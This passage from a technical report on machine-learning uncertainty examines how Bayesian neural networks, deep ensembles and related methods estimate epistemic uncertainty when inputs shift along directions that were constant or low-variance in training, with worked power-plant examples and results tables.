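Pixelation disturbs many directions at once, so the 25-point gap is less direct evidence for the mechanism than the noise experiment. The wider pattern does fit the mechanism, since noise corruptions, which break constant combinations, hurt the Bayesian networks most, and corruptions that shift, rotate or stretch MNIST digits hurt them least. One exception is STL-10, a different photograph dataset that shares nine classes, where the Bayesian network beat the MAP solution but not a deep ensemble.

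Izmailov and colleagues also tested what happens with very few training images. Fifty images can differ from each other in at most 49 directions, so at least 735 of the 784 pixel dimensions are constant in the training set purely by chance. The accuracies on ordinary MNIST digits were:

| Training images | MAP | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.2% | 90.3% |

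In this case, a held-out test does reveal the problem. New digits vary along most of the directions that were constant by chance in the training data, so the test set already contains the shift. With 1,000 images, the remaining low-variance directions are mostly the same in training and test data, so the test no longer reveals the problem.

### Accuracy and uncertainty

The noise experiment measured only accuracy, so its results do not show whether the networks misclassified noisy digits with high or low confidence. Low confidence on those digits would be a success for the uncertainty estimates, even though the predictions were wrong.

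For corrupted photographs, the appendices report log-likelihood and expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. By both measures, the small Bayesian network was better than the MAP solution on average, but much worse than a deep ensemble at high levels of corruption. At the highest level, it was worse than the MAP solution on both measures for pixelation and for one type of noise. For the larger ResNet-20, the Bayesian network's average log-likelihood at that level was slightly worse than the MAP solution's.

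A model can have much lower accuracy than another and still get a better log-likelihood. With ResNet-20, the MAP network classifies 69% of pixelated images correctly and the Bayesian network 44%. Suppose, with invented confidences, that the MAP network always assigns 99% probability to its predicted class, the Bayesian network always assigns 44%, and both spread the remainder evenly over the other nine classes. The Bayesian network would then have the better average log-likelihood, at −1.92 compared with −2.12 for the MAP network.

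Izmailov and colleagues did not test whether the Bayesian network's uncertainty can detect shift by separating noisy digits from clean ones, but their propositions suggest that it would. Each sampled network has its own random weights along the constant directions, so a large shift should push different samples towards different classes and flatten the averaged probabilities. The MAP network gives a digit exactly the same probabilities before and after a shift along a constant direction, so its confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5. The earlier HMC paper did measure detection, with AUROCs of 0.857 for CIFAR-100 and 0.881 for street-number photographs, but those datasets contain images of different things rather than familiar images shifted along low-variance components.

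Another argument in the appendix is that a model with good uncertainty estimates should not be highly uncertain about an image that is slightly unusual but clearly recognisable. This is a fair objection for speckled digits, but it depends on knowing that the disturbed direction is irrelevant, which the operator of the power plant does not know.

### Doubts about the sampler

*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) questioned whether HMC had reached the true posterior. It reanalysed the released ResNet-20 samples, which came from three independent runs, or chains. If each chain had explored the posterior well, all three should have made nearly the same predictions. Their predictions matched on 90% of clean test images but on fewer than 60% of images under some corruptions. Resampling within a single chain gave agreement above 94%,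 so a small number of samples cannot explain the gap.

This is a serious objection to treating any of the ResNet-20 figures as the performance of the exact posterior. It is a much weaker objection to the explanation based on constant directions. Along those directions, the landscape is an exact parabola, so the particle oscillates with a period of 2πα. Izmailov and colleagues set the length of each simulated path to πα/2, a quarter of that period, after which the particle's position depends only on its random initial momentum and not on where it started. Apart from small numerical errors, each accepted iteration therefore draws a fresh weight from the prior along each constant direction, even if the chain explores the rest of the posterior poorly.

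Sharma and colleagues also ran HMC on small regression problems, sampling some weights and fixing the others at their MAP values. They sorted each dataset by one input and held out the middle 10% as a shift test. As they sampled more weights, performance on this gap improved and then worsened, while on random splits it improved and then levelled off. They sampled the weights with the largest MAP values first, so the weights that MAP training had shrunk to nearly zero were sampled last. Harm from sampling those weights would explain the final decline. The result is only suggestive, though, because a gap in the middle of a well-covered range isn't a low-variance direction.

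### Why cruder methods do better

Several popular approximations to Bayesian inference hold up well on corrupted images, although the more faithful posterior does badly. Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to the methods' similarity to MAP training. A deep ensemble averages several approximate MAP solutions. SWAG fits a normal distribution to weights from the last stages of training, by which time weight decay has shrunk the combinations of weights that the training data do not determine. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off neurons in one trained network, which won't make the network respond to an input direction if it didn't already.

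Mean-field variational inference avoids the problem for another reason. It approximates the posterior with an independent normal distribution for each weight. Suppose two inputs are always equal in training. The data then determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, so the true posterior is narrow along the sum and wide along the difference. Independent distributions can't reproduce that shape. To keep the sum accurate, the method has to make the distributions of both weights narrow, which also makes the distribution of the difference narrow. The method doesn't avoid the problem when a single pixel is always black in training, because an independent distribution can match the prior for that pixel's weight perfectly.

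The MNIST results roughly follow this reasoning:

| Accuracy on MNIST | MAP | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |

These methods are robust because they have too little epistemic uncertainty along the constant directions, which helps them in a test where the labels stay the same. They do not represent the missing evidence any better.

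In MAP training, the training loss has no slope along a constant direction, so only weight decay changes the weights there. Without weight decay, they stay at their random starting values. Izmailov and colleagues found that training without weight decay remained competitive because the usual starting values are small, and that larger ones made the network less robust to most corruptions. In a deep ensemble, these starting values also affect whether the members disagree.

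Sharpening the posterior has a similar effect to MAP training. A "cold" posterior raises the density to the power 1/T with T below 1, which multiplies the variance along a constant direction by T. At the temperature of 0.01 used in the main experiments, the random weights along that direction shrink by a factor of ten. Cold posteriors improved accuracy under some noise corruptions, as expected, but helped little on average and worsened results on brightened MNIST digits.

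### A prior matched to the training variance

Izmailov and colleagues' remedy is the prior from the previous section, EmpCov (for "empirical covariance"), which matches the variance of the first-layer weights to the training variance of the inputs. The prior is N(0, αΣ + εI), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs or, for a convolutional network, of the image patches. Along a constant direction the prior variance is only ε, so the weights are still random draws from the prior but are too small to have much effect.

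With this prior, Bayesian networks became competitive with deep ensembles on most shifts. On corrupted photographs, they had the best accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration of the Bayesian variants. The prior did not help in every case. In the table, Shift-MNIST is a dataset in which ten added pixels reveal the correct class during training but not at test time.

| Test | Standard normal prior | EmpCov prior |
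|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, convolutional network, accuracy | 32.7% | 58.3% |
| Impulse noise, convolutional network, accuracy | 90.7% | 96.5% |
| Shift-MNIST, fully connected network, accuracy | 90.8% | 87.0% |
| Shift-MNIST, fully connected network, log-likelihood | −0.598 | −1.146 |

On Shift-MNIST, the misleading pixels dominate the largest principal components, so the prior allows them larger weights. High variance in the training data did not mean that a direction would be useful at test time. Izmailov and colleagues give a similar example of digits on patterned wallpaper, where the wallpaper could account for far more variance than the digits.

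The opposite error matters more for environmental variables. EmpCov relies on an assumption, made without labels, that low-variance directions have little effect on the target. In the first section's example, the components of the correlated air temperature and exhaust pressure have variances of 1.98 and 0.02. With α = 1 and a negligible ε, the prior standard deviation of a neuron's input is 1.99 when both readings are one standard deviation above their means. It is 0.2 when one reading is one standard deviation above its mean and the other is one below, although that point is ten training standard deviations out along the difference direction. EmpCov multiplies the squared shift along each component by its training variance, whereas leverage divides by it, so for a shift of a given size, the prior makes the network least responsive in the direction where leverage is highest.

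When inputs are standardised, EmpCov no longer suppresses a nearly constant air temperature. It suppresses only low-variance combinations of correlated inputs. Standardising is a routine preprocessing step, so an engineer could switch the assumption about air temperature on or off without noticing.

EmpCov helped little against brightness and fog corruptions in the convolutional MNIST network. Both corruptions raise the average pixel value, which changes a filter's output by the increase times the sum of the filter's weights. Izmailov and colleagues then added a prior that pulls this sum towards zero, and accuracy on both corruptions improved substantially. This prior encodes the explicit assumption that overall brightness should not affect the class, which a subject expert can accept or reject.

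### Randomness in the nodes instead of the weights

In *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022) avoid random first-layer weights. Their networks learn a single value for each weight, as in MAP training, and multiply each neuron's output by a random variable whose distribution they also learn. Trinh and colleagues interpret these multipliers as simulated corruptions during training, and add a term to the training objective that rewards more varied multipliers.

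On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, these networks had lower error and better log-likelihood than SWAG and the other baselines, while SWAG did best on CIFAR-10. The networks' calibration on clean CIFAR-100 images was worse than the baselines', but it declined much less as corruption increased. More varied multipliers improved performance on severe corruptions up to a point, but somewhat reduced it on clean images.

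Trinh and colleagues note that keeping single values for the weights avoids the problem that Izmailov and colleagues identified. It also removes the corresponding uncertainty. In their main benchmarks, the multipliers act only on neuron outputs, so if training has set a neuron's response to some input direction to zero, every multiplier leaves it at zero. Neither the sampled predictions nor their spread then changes along that direction.

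## Deep ensembles when training leaves a direction undetermined

The members of a deep ensemble share an architecture, and usually a training set, but start from different random weights. Their disagreement is the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty. For regression, disagreement is the variance of the members' predictions. For classification, the usual measure is mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged class probabilities minus the average entropy of each member's probabilities. Mutual information is zero when all members give the same probabilities and highest when they are fully confident in different classes.

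Each member is close to a MAP solution, which helps the ensemble's accuracy on corrupted images. Whether the members disagree along a low-variance direction depends on the scale of the initial weights, the length of training and the strength of weight decay. Engineers usually choose these settings for other reasons.

### The initial weights survive

A linear model predicts w·x, with centred inputs as before. Each step of gradient descent on the squared error changes w by a multiple of Xᵀ(y − Xw), a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the training inputs never vary along some direction, this sum has no component along it, so no step changes w in that direction. After training, the weight along that direction still has its random initial value.

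*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) derives the resulting disagreement between ensemble members for a model with more input dimensions than examples. Each initial weight has mean 0 and standard deviation α, and P_N projects onto the directions in which the training inputs did not vary. Training to convergence brings all members to the same weights along every other direction, so the variance of their predictions at a test input x is α²‖P_N x‖². The exact posterior variance is τ²‖P_N x‖², where τ is the standard deviation of the prior.

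The two formulas differ only in scale. The posterior's scale, τ, is an assumption about how strongly an input might affect the target, while the ensemble's scale, α, is a setting of the optimiser. With α = 0.1, τ = 1 and a shift of 3 along a constant input, the ensemble's standard deviation is 0.3 and the posterior's is 3. If the true coefficient is 2, the resulting error of 6 is 2 posterior standard deviations but 20 ensemble standard deviations.

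Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 inputs and 20 training examples. Across a wide range of initial scales, the measured variance differed from the formula by a median of 1.9%. The measured variance matched the posterior variance only where α equaled τ.

*Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) extends the result to normally distributed initial weights with any mean and covariance. The trained members keep that mean and covariance along the undetermined directions. In a linear model, an engineer could therefore choose the initial distribution from knowledge of the plant. Initial temperature coefficients with a standard deviation of 0.5 MW per degree would give a spread of 11.5 MW at 38 °C if every training record was at 15 °C. This is harder in a deep network because a first-layer weight does not correspond to an effect in megawatts.

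### Small variance and long training

A direction with a small but nonzero training variance λ provides only a weak gradient. If the loss is half the mean squared error and the step size is η, each step multiplies the remaining influence of the initial weight by 1 − ηλ, so the fraction left after t steps is (1 − ηλ)^t. For η = 0.1, λ = 0.0001 and t = 1,000, this is about 0.99, so the weight is almost untrained. With λ = 1 and the same η, only about 1% of the initial weight is left after 44 steps.

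These values match the two-input linear model from earlier in the report, where x₂ had a standard deviation of 0.01 and the least-squares estimate of its coefficient had a standard error of 10. The table shows how longer training affects a large ensemble with α = 0.1 if the true coefficient is 2 and the test input moves by 3 along x₂. The errors exclude noise in the target, and all figures are calculated.

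| Training steps | Initial weight left | Ensemble standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.30 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.27 | 6.1 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0.11 | 19.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.00001 | 30.0 |

Longer training makes the ensemble both more confident and less accurate. All members see the same 100 examples, so they converge to the same least-squares estimate, which is mostly noise. The posterior standard deviation at this point is about 3, and the ensemble's standard deviation never rises much above a tenth of that.

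Early stopping preserves some disagreement between ensemble members, but held-out data are of little use for choosing when to stop. The error in the coefficient of x₂ adds 0.0004 to the held-out mean squared error after 1,000 steps and 0.01 after a million, compared with a noise variance of 1.

Standardising x₂ has the same effect as training for much longer. The variance of x₂ becomes 1, so 1,000 steps remove nearly all of the initial weight. The ensemble members then agree on a prediction that is typically wrong by 30. In the Bayesian version of this model, standardising also led to errors of about 30, but the stated standard deviation rose with them. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's steps by the size of its recent gradients, can also train a weak direction much faster than the table suggests.

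### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at each step, including weights that the data do not determine. In the two-input example, a decay strength of 0.01 corresponds to the unit prior used earlier. With this decay, the ensemble's standard deviation at a shift of 3 along x₂ falls from 0.3 at the start of training to 0.11 after 1,000 steps and 0.00001 after 10,000.

All members converge to the MAP solution, so the ensemble's prediction matches the Bayesian one. However, its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is zero, while the posterior standard deviation is about 3.

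One remedy, called anchoring, is to pull each member's weights towards their own random starting values instead of towards zero. The weight along a direction that is constant in the training data then stays at its starting value. Young notes, citing earlier work, that anchored ensembles can provide posterior samples if their starting values are drawn from the prior. The analyst still has to choose that prior and can't use the training data to confirm the choice.

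Some indirect evidence suggests that weight decay has a similar effect in neural networks. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) compares internal representations across 96 pairs of training runs on 250,000 examples. With weight decay on the last part of the network, all 96 pairs agreed within a preset tolerance on two similarity measures. Without it, only 39 pairs agreed on one measure and 45 on the other, or 58 and 79 when the initial weights were a tenth as large. These counts support the linear result only loosely, because the runs in a pair also used different training subsets and similar representations don't guarantee similar predictions under shift.

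### Agreement on an average answer

Ensemble members can also agree because training has a single best answer, even when that answer averages over possibilities that the data cannot distinguish. Young constructs an example with a hidden coin. The label at a certain test input is 1 with probability 0.9 if the coin lands heads and 0.1 if it lands tails. The model's data come from a different input and contain no information about the coin.

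Young trained ensembles of eight small networks to predict the label at the test input, with the coin varying between training cases. The best forecast over all cases is 50%, and every member learned it. Mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, but the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats.

The 50% forecast is correct, so it would pass a calibration test. But the ensemble wrongly reports nearly all of the uncertainty as aleatoric. An operator might conclude that more data would not help, although one labelled observation at the test input would reduce the true epistemic part from 0.368 to 0.146 nats.

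This result mainly concerns models trained across many datasets. Suppose an engineer trains an ensemble on records from hundreds of power plants that respond differently to heat, then applies it to a new plant whose only records are from a mild spring. The members may all predict the average plant's response to a heatwave, and so agree closely, even though the new plant's own response is unknown. An ordinary ensemble trained on one plant's records is closer to the linear case, where disagreement depends on the initial weights.

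### Wide neural networks

*Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) shows how much of the linear argument carries over to neural networks. Training a very wide network to a good fit changes each weight only slightly, so a first-order expansion around the initial weights describes the trained network well. Training is then equivalent to linear regression with the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights as inputs. The neural tangent kernel contains the dot products of these gradients for pairs of examples.

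Under this approximation, a member's prediction at x is its initial output at x plus a correction. The correction is a weighted sum of the changes training had to make to the outputs at the training points, and each weight depends on how similar the gradient at that point is to the gradient at x. Close to the training data, the correction cancels most of the random initial output. If a pixel that was black in every training image is not black in x, the correction does not cancel the contribution of that pixel's first-layer weights, because they had no gradient on any training image.

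The scale of that contribution depends on the architecture. In the networks that Kobayashi and colleagues analyse, a first-layer weight starts with a standard deviation of √(2/m), where m is the number of inputs. This is 0.71 for a power-plant model with four inputs and 0.14 for one with 100. An engineer who added 96 sensors would therefore reduce the typical size of the random initial weight on air temperature by a factor of five, without learning anything about the effect of temperature.

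Members of finite width also disagree because their gradients at the initial weights differ, which gives each member a different kernel. Kobayashi and colleagues show that this part of the variance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/width. In trained networks, they separated it from the noise due to the initial functions. They removed that noise by subtracting each member's initial output from its final output. To isolate the noise instead, they started all members from the same weights and replaced the shared initial output with that of a different untrained network for each member.

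They then measured how well disagreement separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The AUROCs were:

| Training data and network | Unfamiliar images | Standard ensemble | Initial outputs removed | Only initial outputs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Clothing | 0.974 | 0.924 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Street numbers | 0.557 | 0.554 | 0.455 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.884 | 0.791 | 0.864 |
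| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, squared error | Street numbers | 0.863 | 0.880 | 0.841 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, cross-entropy | Street numbers | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.894 |

On MNIST, the initial outputs clearly help detection. On CIFAR-10, their effect depends on the unfamiliar dataset. An AUROC of 0.455 means that ensemble members disagreed slightly less about street numbers than about ordinary test photographs. In the WideResNet, a much larger network, removing the initial outputs made little difference or helped slightly. Kobayashi and colleagues marked improvements there at a lenient threshold of p < 0.2, and they do not claim that their theory holds for this network.

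The experiments are good evidence that randomness from initialisation can survive training in real networks and affect detection. They are weaker evidence about low-variance directions, because the images of clothing and street numbers differ from the training images in many directions at once.

### Training randomness and data sampling

Jain and Bates (2025) give a more favourable account of deep ensembles in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They start from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by refitting a model to randomly reweighted versions of the training data. With neural networks, the refitted models differ both because the data weights differ and because training is random. Jain and Bates trained an ensemble on each reweighted dataset, which let them split the mutual information into parts due to data sampling and training randomness.

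On average, data sampling contributed 0.21 times as much as training randomness on CIFAR-10, 0.50 times on ImageNet (a set of 1.28 million photographs), 0.55 times on images of skin lesions and 0.42 times on news articles. An ordinary deep ensemble recovered between 83% and 94% of the training-randomness part. The ensembles therefore captured between about 54% and 78% of the bootstrap's total.

Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture the largest part of a sound estimate of epistemic uncertainty. That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary test points, the only ones they measured. Their proof that the bootstrap converges to the Bayesian value requires that the data determine the model's parameters as the sample grows, which doesn't happen when an input is constant in the training data.

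Reweighting the examples doesn't help either. An input that is constant in the training set stays constant however the examples are reweighted, so data sampling adds no disagreement along that direction, and all the disagreement comes from the initial weights. Jain and Bates suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. For a heatwave, though, adding members would only measure the effect of the initial scale more precisely.

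If the input varies slightly in the training data, the bootstrap can reveal uncertainty that an ordinary ensemble misses. In the two-input example after a million steps, members trained on the same data all agree, while the predictions of members trained on reweighted data would have a standard deviation of about 30 at the shifted point, which matches these members' typical error.

### Graph networks

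*Deep Ensembles* (2019) used image classifiers to argue that random initialisation alone leads ensemble members to learn different functions. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) found much less variety among ensemble members that were graph neural networks, in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* These networks make predictions about connected items, such as road sensors or atoms, and each layer combines an item's data with that of its neighbours.

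Vieira and colleagues compared a single graph network with an ensemble of five on eight datasets. Ensembles in computer vision typically assign about 20% more likelihood to each test label than a single network. The graph ensembles gained less than 1% in classification, and usually about 5% and at most 14% in regression. Most of the gain came from more accurate average predictions. In regression, replacing the ensemble's variance with that of one randomly chosen member gave nearly the same likelihood on two of the three datasets in this test.

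The problem was clearest in predicting traffic speeds on a road network. The ensemble's average NLL was 2.39, worse than the 1.37 of a trivial model that predicts the same normal distribution for every sensor. A Gaussian process on the same network, whose uncertainty rises with distance from the labelled sensors, scored 0.98.

Vieira and colleagues also tested covariate shift on their two largest datasets with predictions for individual nodes. They ranked the nodes by clustering coefficient, the share of a node's neighbours that are connected to each other, then trained on the nodes with the lowest values and tested on those with the highest. The ensemble's R² (the share of variance in the target that it explains) fell from 0.599 to 0.360 on the regression dataset, and its average precision fell from 0.617 to 0.474 on the classification dataset. Its gain in likelihood over a single network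 stayed below 3% on the regression dataset and below 1% on the classification dataset.

The errors therefore grew, but the benefit of having several members did not. For classification, a small gain from ensembling implies that the members gave similar probabilities to the correct class. For regression, it is less direct evidence of agreement, because members can disagree without improving the likelihood. The split also moves the test nodes to a different part of the graph rather than along a known low-variance input direction.

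Weight decay cannot explain the result, because Vieira and colleagues set it to zero for both datasets. In the networks where they tested it, averaging the members' weights into one network generally made it worse than a single member, so the members had different weights even though they computed nearly the same function.

Vieira and colleagues attribute this to smoothing. All members fit the labelled nodes, so they agree there. If predictions also change little between neighbours, the members cannot differ much elsewhere. For members that fit the labels exactly, they prove that the total variance over all nodes is at most (ρ − E_min)/λ_U.

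ρ is an upper limit on the members' average roughness, where roughness is the sum of squared differences between predictions at neighbouring nodes. E_min is the lowest roughness of any function that fits the labels, so ρ − E_min is the roughness left over for disagreement between members. The eigenvalue λ_U measures how well the graph connects unlabelled nodes to labelled ones. It is 1 for a single unlabelled node attached to a labelled node and 0.022 for a chain of ten. The same leftover roughness therefore allows 45 times as much total variance in the chain.

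The bound is a plausible explanation, but it is incomplete because it does not cover how networks train. On the traffic data, a Bayesian network of the same family had an NLL of 1.32, much better than the ensemble's, so smoothing does not rule out useful uncertainty estimates. But smoothing amounts to assuming that neighbours have similar targets, and the members' agreement is only as reliable as that assumption.

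### Classifiers far from the training data

In a linear regression ensemble, disagreement keeps growing with distance along an undetermined direction. Disagreement between classifiers' predicted probabilities is bounded because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Ulmer and Cinà prove in *Know Your Limits* (2021) that several common uncertainty measures for ReLU classifiers converge to fixed values as one input feature grows without limit.

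A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and inside each region every class score is a linear function of the inputs plus a constant. A point moving in one direction along an input axis eventually enters a region it never leaves, because a straight line cannot return to a convex region it has left and there are only finitely many regions to enter.

In that last region, the class scores change at constant rates. The softmax function converts scores into probabilities based on their differences, so the probability of the class whose score grows fastest approaches 1. If two classes tie for the fastest growth, their probabilities approach fixed values that sum to 1. Each ensemble member's probabilities therefore approach fixed values, and so does any continuous function of these probabilities. Ulmer and Cinà prove this for the highest class probability, the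 variance of the class probabilities, predictive entropy and mutual information.

The proof assumes that in the final region, every input affects every class score in every member. Weight decay can break this assumption by shrinking the weights on an input that is constant in training to zero. The ensemble's uncertainty then does not change at all as that input moves away from its training value.

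A fixed value need not be a low one. Take two members that both give the correct class a score advantage of 3, and suppose that their surviving initial weights on a constant input are 0.1 and −0.1. As that input moves, the probabilities they give to the correct class are:

| Shift | Member with weight 0.1 | Member with weight −0.1 | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 0 |
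| 3 | 96% | 94% | 0.002 |
| 46 | >99.9% | 17% | 0.45 |
| 300 | 100% | 0% | 0.69 |

The members hardly disagree after a small shift but predict opposite classes after a large one. As the shift grows further, mutual information stays at its maximum for two classes. If both weights were positive, both members would become more certain of the same class, and mutual information would return to zero. With five members and random signs, all five weights share a sign in one ensemble out of 16.

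Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. Their theorem rules out an uncertainty score that keeps rising with distance, but it doesn't determine whether the score levels off above or below its values on ordinary data. They acknowledge that it is an open question how this level depends on the diversity of the ensemble members.

Ulmer and Cinà experimented on the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. Single networks, Monte Carlo dropout and standard ensembles all had large regions far from the data where uncertainty barely changed. Uncertainty still varied near decision boundaries that extended outwards at an angle to the axes. An anchored ensemble had fewer uniform regions, which they suggest could be because its members were more diverse.

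### Broken correlations

A test input that breaks a training correlation is also shifted along a low-variance direction. One such direction is the difference between air temperature and exhaust pressure, which has a training variance of 0.02. With a step size of 0.1 and no weight decay, each member of a linear ensemble keeps 13.5% of its initial weight along that direction after 1,000 steps. The two readings move in opposite directions in the hour after the condenser change. For that hour, an initial scale of 0.1 gives an ensemble spread of 0.02, while the posterior standard deviation is 0.82, so the members agree far too closely.

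Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, trained ensembles on images with a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in training but not in use. They sorted the MNIST digits 1 to 9 into three classes and marked the classes with red, green and blue. The colour covered either the whole image or a single pixel, and they marked 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. Each ensemble had three small convolutional networks trained on 10,000 images.

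The main test measured disagreement on uncoloured images of 0, a digit the networks had never seen. A separate test measured accuracy on digits from the training classes, also without the colour cue. The accuracies below are from the end of training.

| Cue in training | Images with cue | Accuracy without cue | Disagreement on the digit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97% | Varied, rarely complete |
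| Whole-image colour | 50% | 95% | Somewhat higher |
| Whole-image colour | 95% | 67% | Near the maximum |
| Whole-image colour | 100% | 41% | Near the maximum |
| One coloured pixel | 50% | 87% | Similar to no cue |
| One coloured pixel | 95% | 67% | Higher, but below whole-image colour |
| One coloured pixel | 100% | 68% | Higher at first, then lower |

With strong whole-image colour, the members confidently predicted different classes. Wimmer and colleagues argue that this happens because only one relation between image and label is true, so members that miss it can follow different false ones. Another possible reason is that a white digit contains equal amounts of red, green and blue, so a network that relies on colour receives all three cues at once, and small accidental differences in its weights may decide the class.

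The digit 0 is a harder case than a broken correlation alone, because it is also a new class. When Wimmer and colleagues used familiar digits with the cue removed, disagreement was generally lower, although it stayed high after training with colour on every image. Their plots include only the least confident 20% of predictions, so they show how strong the disagreement can be but not how common it is.

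The ensemble trained without a cue was the most accurate but gave weaker evidence that the digit 0 was unfamiliar, so high disagreement did not indicate a better model. The disagreement was useful as a warning that the colour-trained members had learned something unreliable.

That warning weakened during training when every image contained the single-pixel cue. The members disagreed at first but agreed more in later epochs, even though accuracy without the cue ended at only 68%. Weight decay probably did not cause this change, because at the settings used it would have shrunk an otherwise untrained weight by at most about 2% over all of training. With only three runs per setting, the cause remains unclear.

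Wimmer and colleagues point out that all members of an ensemble can learn the same shortcut, in which case relying on it would not make their predictions differ. For example, the members of a power-plant ensemble could all use exhaust pressure as a substitute for air temperature. After the condenser change, they would make the same error with no rise in disagreement.

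## A Bayesian prior that depends on the test input

An ordinary Bayesian neural network fixes its distribution over the weights before any test input arrives. Slavutsky and Blei propose Variational Inference under Distribution Shifts (VIDS), a method in which that distribution also depends on the test input. They motivate it with an example in which an input feature stays constant during training.

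### A coefficient that the data cannot separate from the intercept

The motivating case is a logistic regression, which computes a score β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ and converts it into the probability of one of two classes. In training, x₁ varies but x₂ always equals ½. At test time, x₂ varies too, with a standard deviation of 1.

The training labels can therefore determine only the sum β₀ + β₂/2. A model with β₀ = 1 and β₂ = 0 gives the same probabilities on every training example as a model with β₀ = 0 and β₂ = 2, but at x₂ = 3.5 their scores differ by 6. (The paper's appendix gives the sum as β₀ + β₂, which would be right if x₂ were fixed at 1.)

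Slavutsky and Blei point out that in a classical Bayesian model, a new test input does not change the posterior over the weights. It can still change the predictive uncertainty, although they conclude otherwise. As in the linear model earlier in the report, the prediction multiplies an uncertain β₂ by the new value of x₂, so its spread grows with the shift.

Suppose that β₀ and β₂ have standard normal priors and that the data determine everything except how the fixed sum β₀ + β₂/2 divides between its two terms. The variance of β₂ is then 0.8, and the score at x₂ = 3.5 has a standard deviation of about 2.7. If β₁x₁ contributes 2 to the score and this sum is zero, the averaged probability falls from 88% at x₂ = ½ to about 74% at x₂ = 3.5, so the classical model does become less confident in the motivating case.

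The classical model does not treat an unlabelled test input as evidence about the weights. *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift* (2021) starts from the same observation and lets the weights depend on a parameter of the input distribution, so unlabelled inputs can change the posterior. Any such method needs an assumption that connects inputs to weights, because we cannot learn how a turbine responds to heat from a forecast of 38 °C alone.

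### The three parts of VIDS

The first part is the prior. For weights θ, training inputs xᵢ and a test input x*, its density is proportional to

exp( ∫ [Σᵢ log p(y | xᵢ, θ) + log p(y | x*, θ)] dy )

The integral runs over possible targets, so the prior uses no real labels. With two classes, the integral is a sum over both labels, and each input counts as if someone had observed it once with each label. For a continuous target, VIDS draws made-up targets evenly from a fixed range and computes how probable each one is under a normal distribution around the model's prediction.

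The second part is an inference network, which avoids fitting a new posterior from scratch for every test input. VIDS first trains an ordinary network and freezes all but the last layer. The frozen part converts each input into a list of features, called an embedding. The inference network takes the average embedding of the training inputs and the embedding of the test input, and outputs a mean and a variance for each last-layer weight. VIDS then samples weights from normal distributions with these means and variances and averages the predictions.

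Training the inference network requires shifted inputs, which the developer usually doesn't have. The third part therefore simulates shifts by drawing many small samples from the training data, with replacement. VIDS relies on the unusual resamples that differ from the full dataset by chance, whereas an ordinary bootstrap relies on resamples that resemble it. Each synthetic environment consists of one resample for training and another for testing.

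VIDS also penalises the variance of performance across environments, to discourage solutions that work only in some of them. The paper's formula adds this variance to an objective that training maximises, which would reward uneven performance. *VIDS-Seg* (Fischer and Özkan Elsen, 2026), a version for medical images, subtracts it instead.

### What the prior does to the uncertainty

The formula matches the description in Slavutsky and Blei's appendix, where the plausible weights "concentrate around specific combinations" when test inputs arrive. Their abstract instead says that the prior "naturally increases uncertainty" for inputs far from the training data.

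In the logistic example, the training inputs leave the prior flat along the undetermined combination of β₀ and β₂. A flat density over an infinite line has no finite integral, so this prior is not yet a proper distribution. The paper avoids this problem with an assumption in a footnote. A test input with a different x₂ adds one made-up observation of each class, which penalises weights that predict either class confidently at that input. If the data determine everything else, the score there then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.8, compared with 2.7 under the normal prior.

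The averaged probability is now exactly 50%, and every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. This is a reasonable way to express complete ignorance, but the result is the same whether x₂ has moved by 0.01 or by 46, because the size of the shift cancels out.

With a continuous target, the made-up values act like one observation at the middle of their range. In a linear model, an extra observation can only reduce the epistemic variance. The next table shows the results of applying the VIDS prior to the earlier two-input model, which had 100 examples, a noise variance of 1 and an x₂ that varied by only 0.01. The calculation gives each made-up observation the same weight as a real one, although the exact weight depends on the width of the range.

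| Shift along x₂ | Epistemic variance without the test-input term | Epistemic variance with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 450 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 45,000 | 1.0 |

The uncertainty still rises as x₂ leaves its training range, but it rises because there is little evidence about x₂'s coefficient, as in any Bayesian model. The test-input term only limits the rise. At a shift of 3, the term reduces the variance as much as a real label would, even though no label was observed. Including 100 such inputs in the prior at once would reduce the variance to 0.01. VIDS avoids this by computing a separate posterior for each test input.

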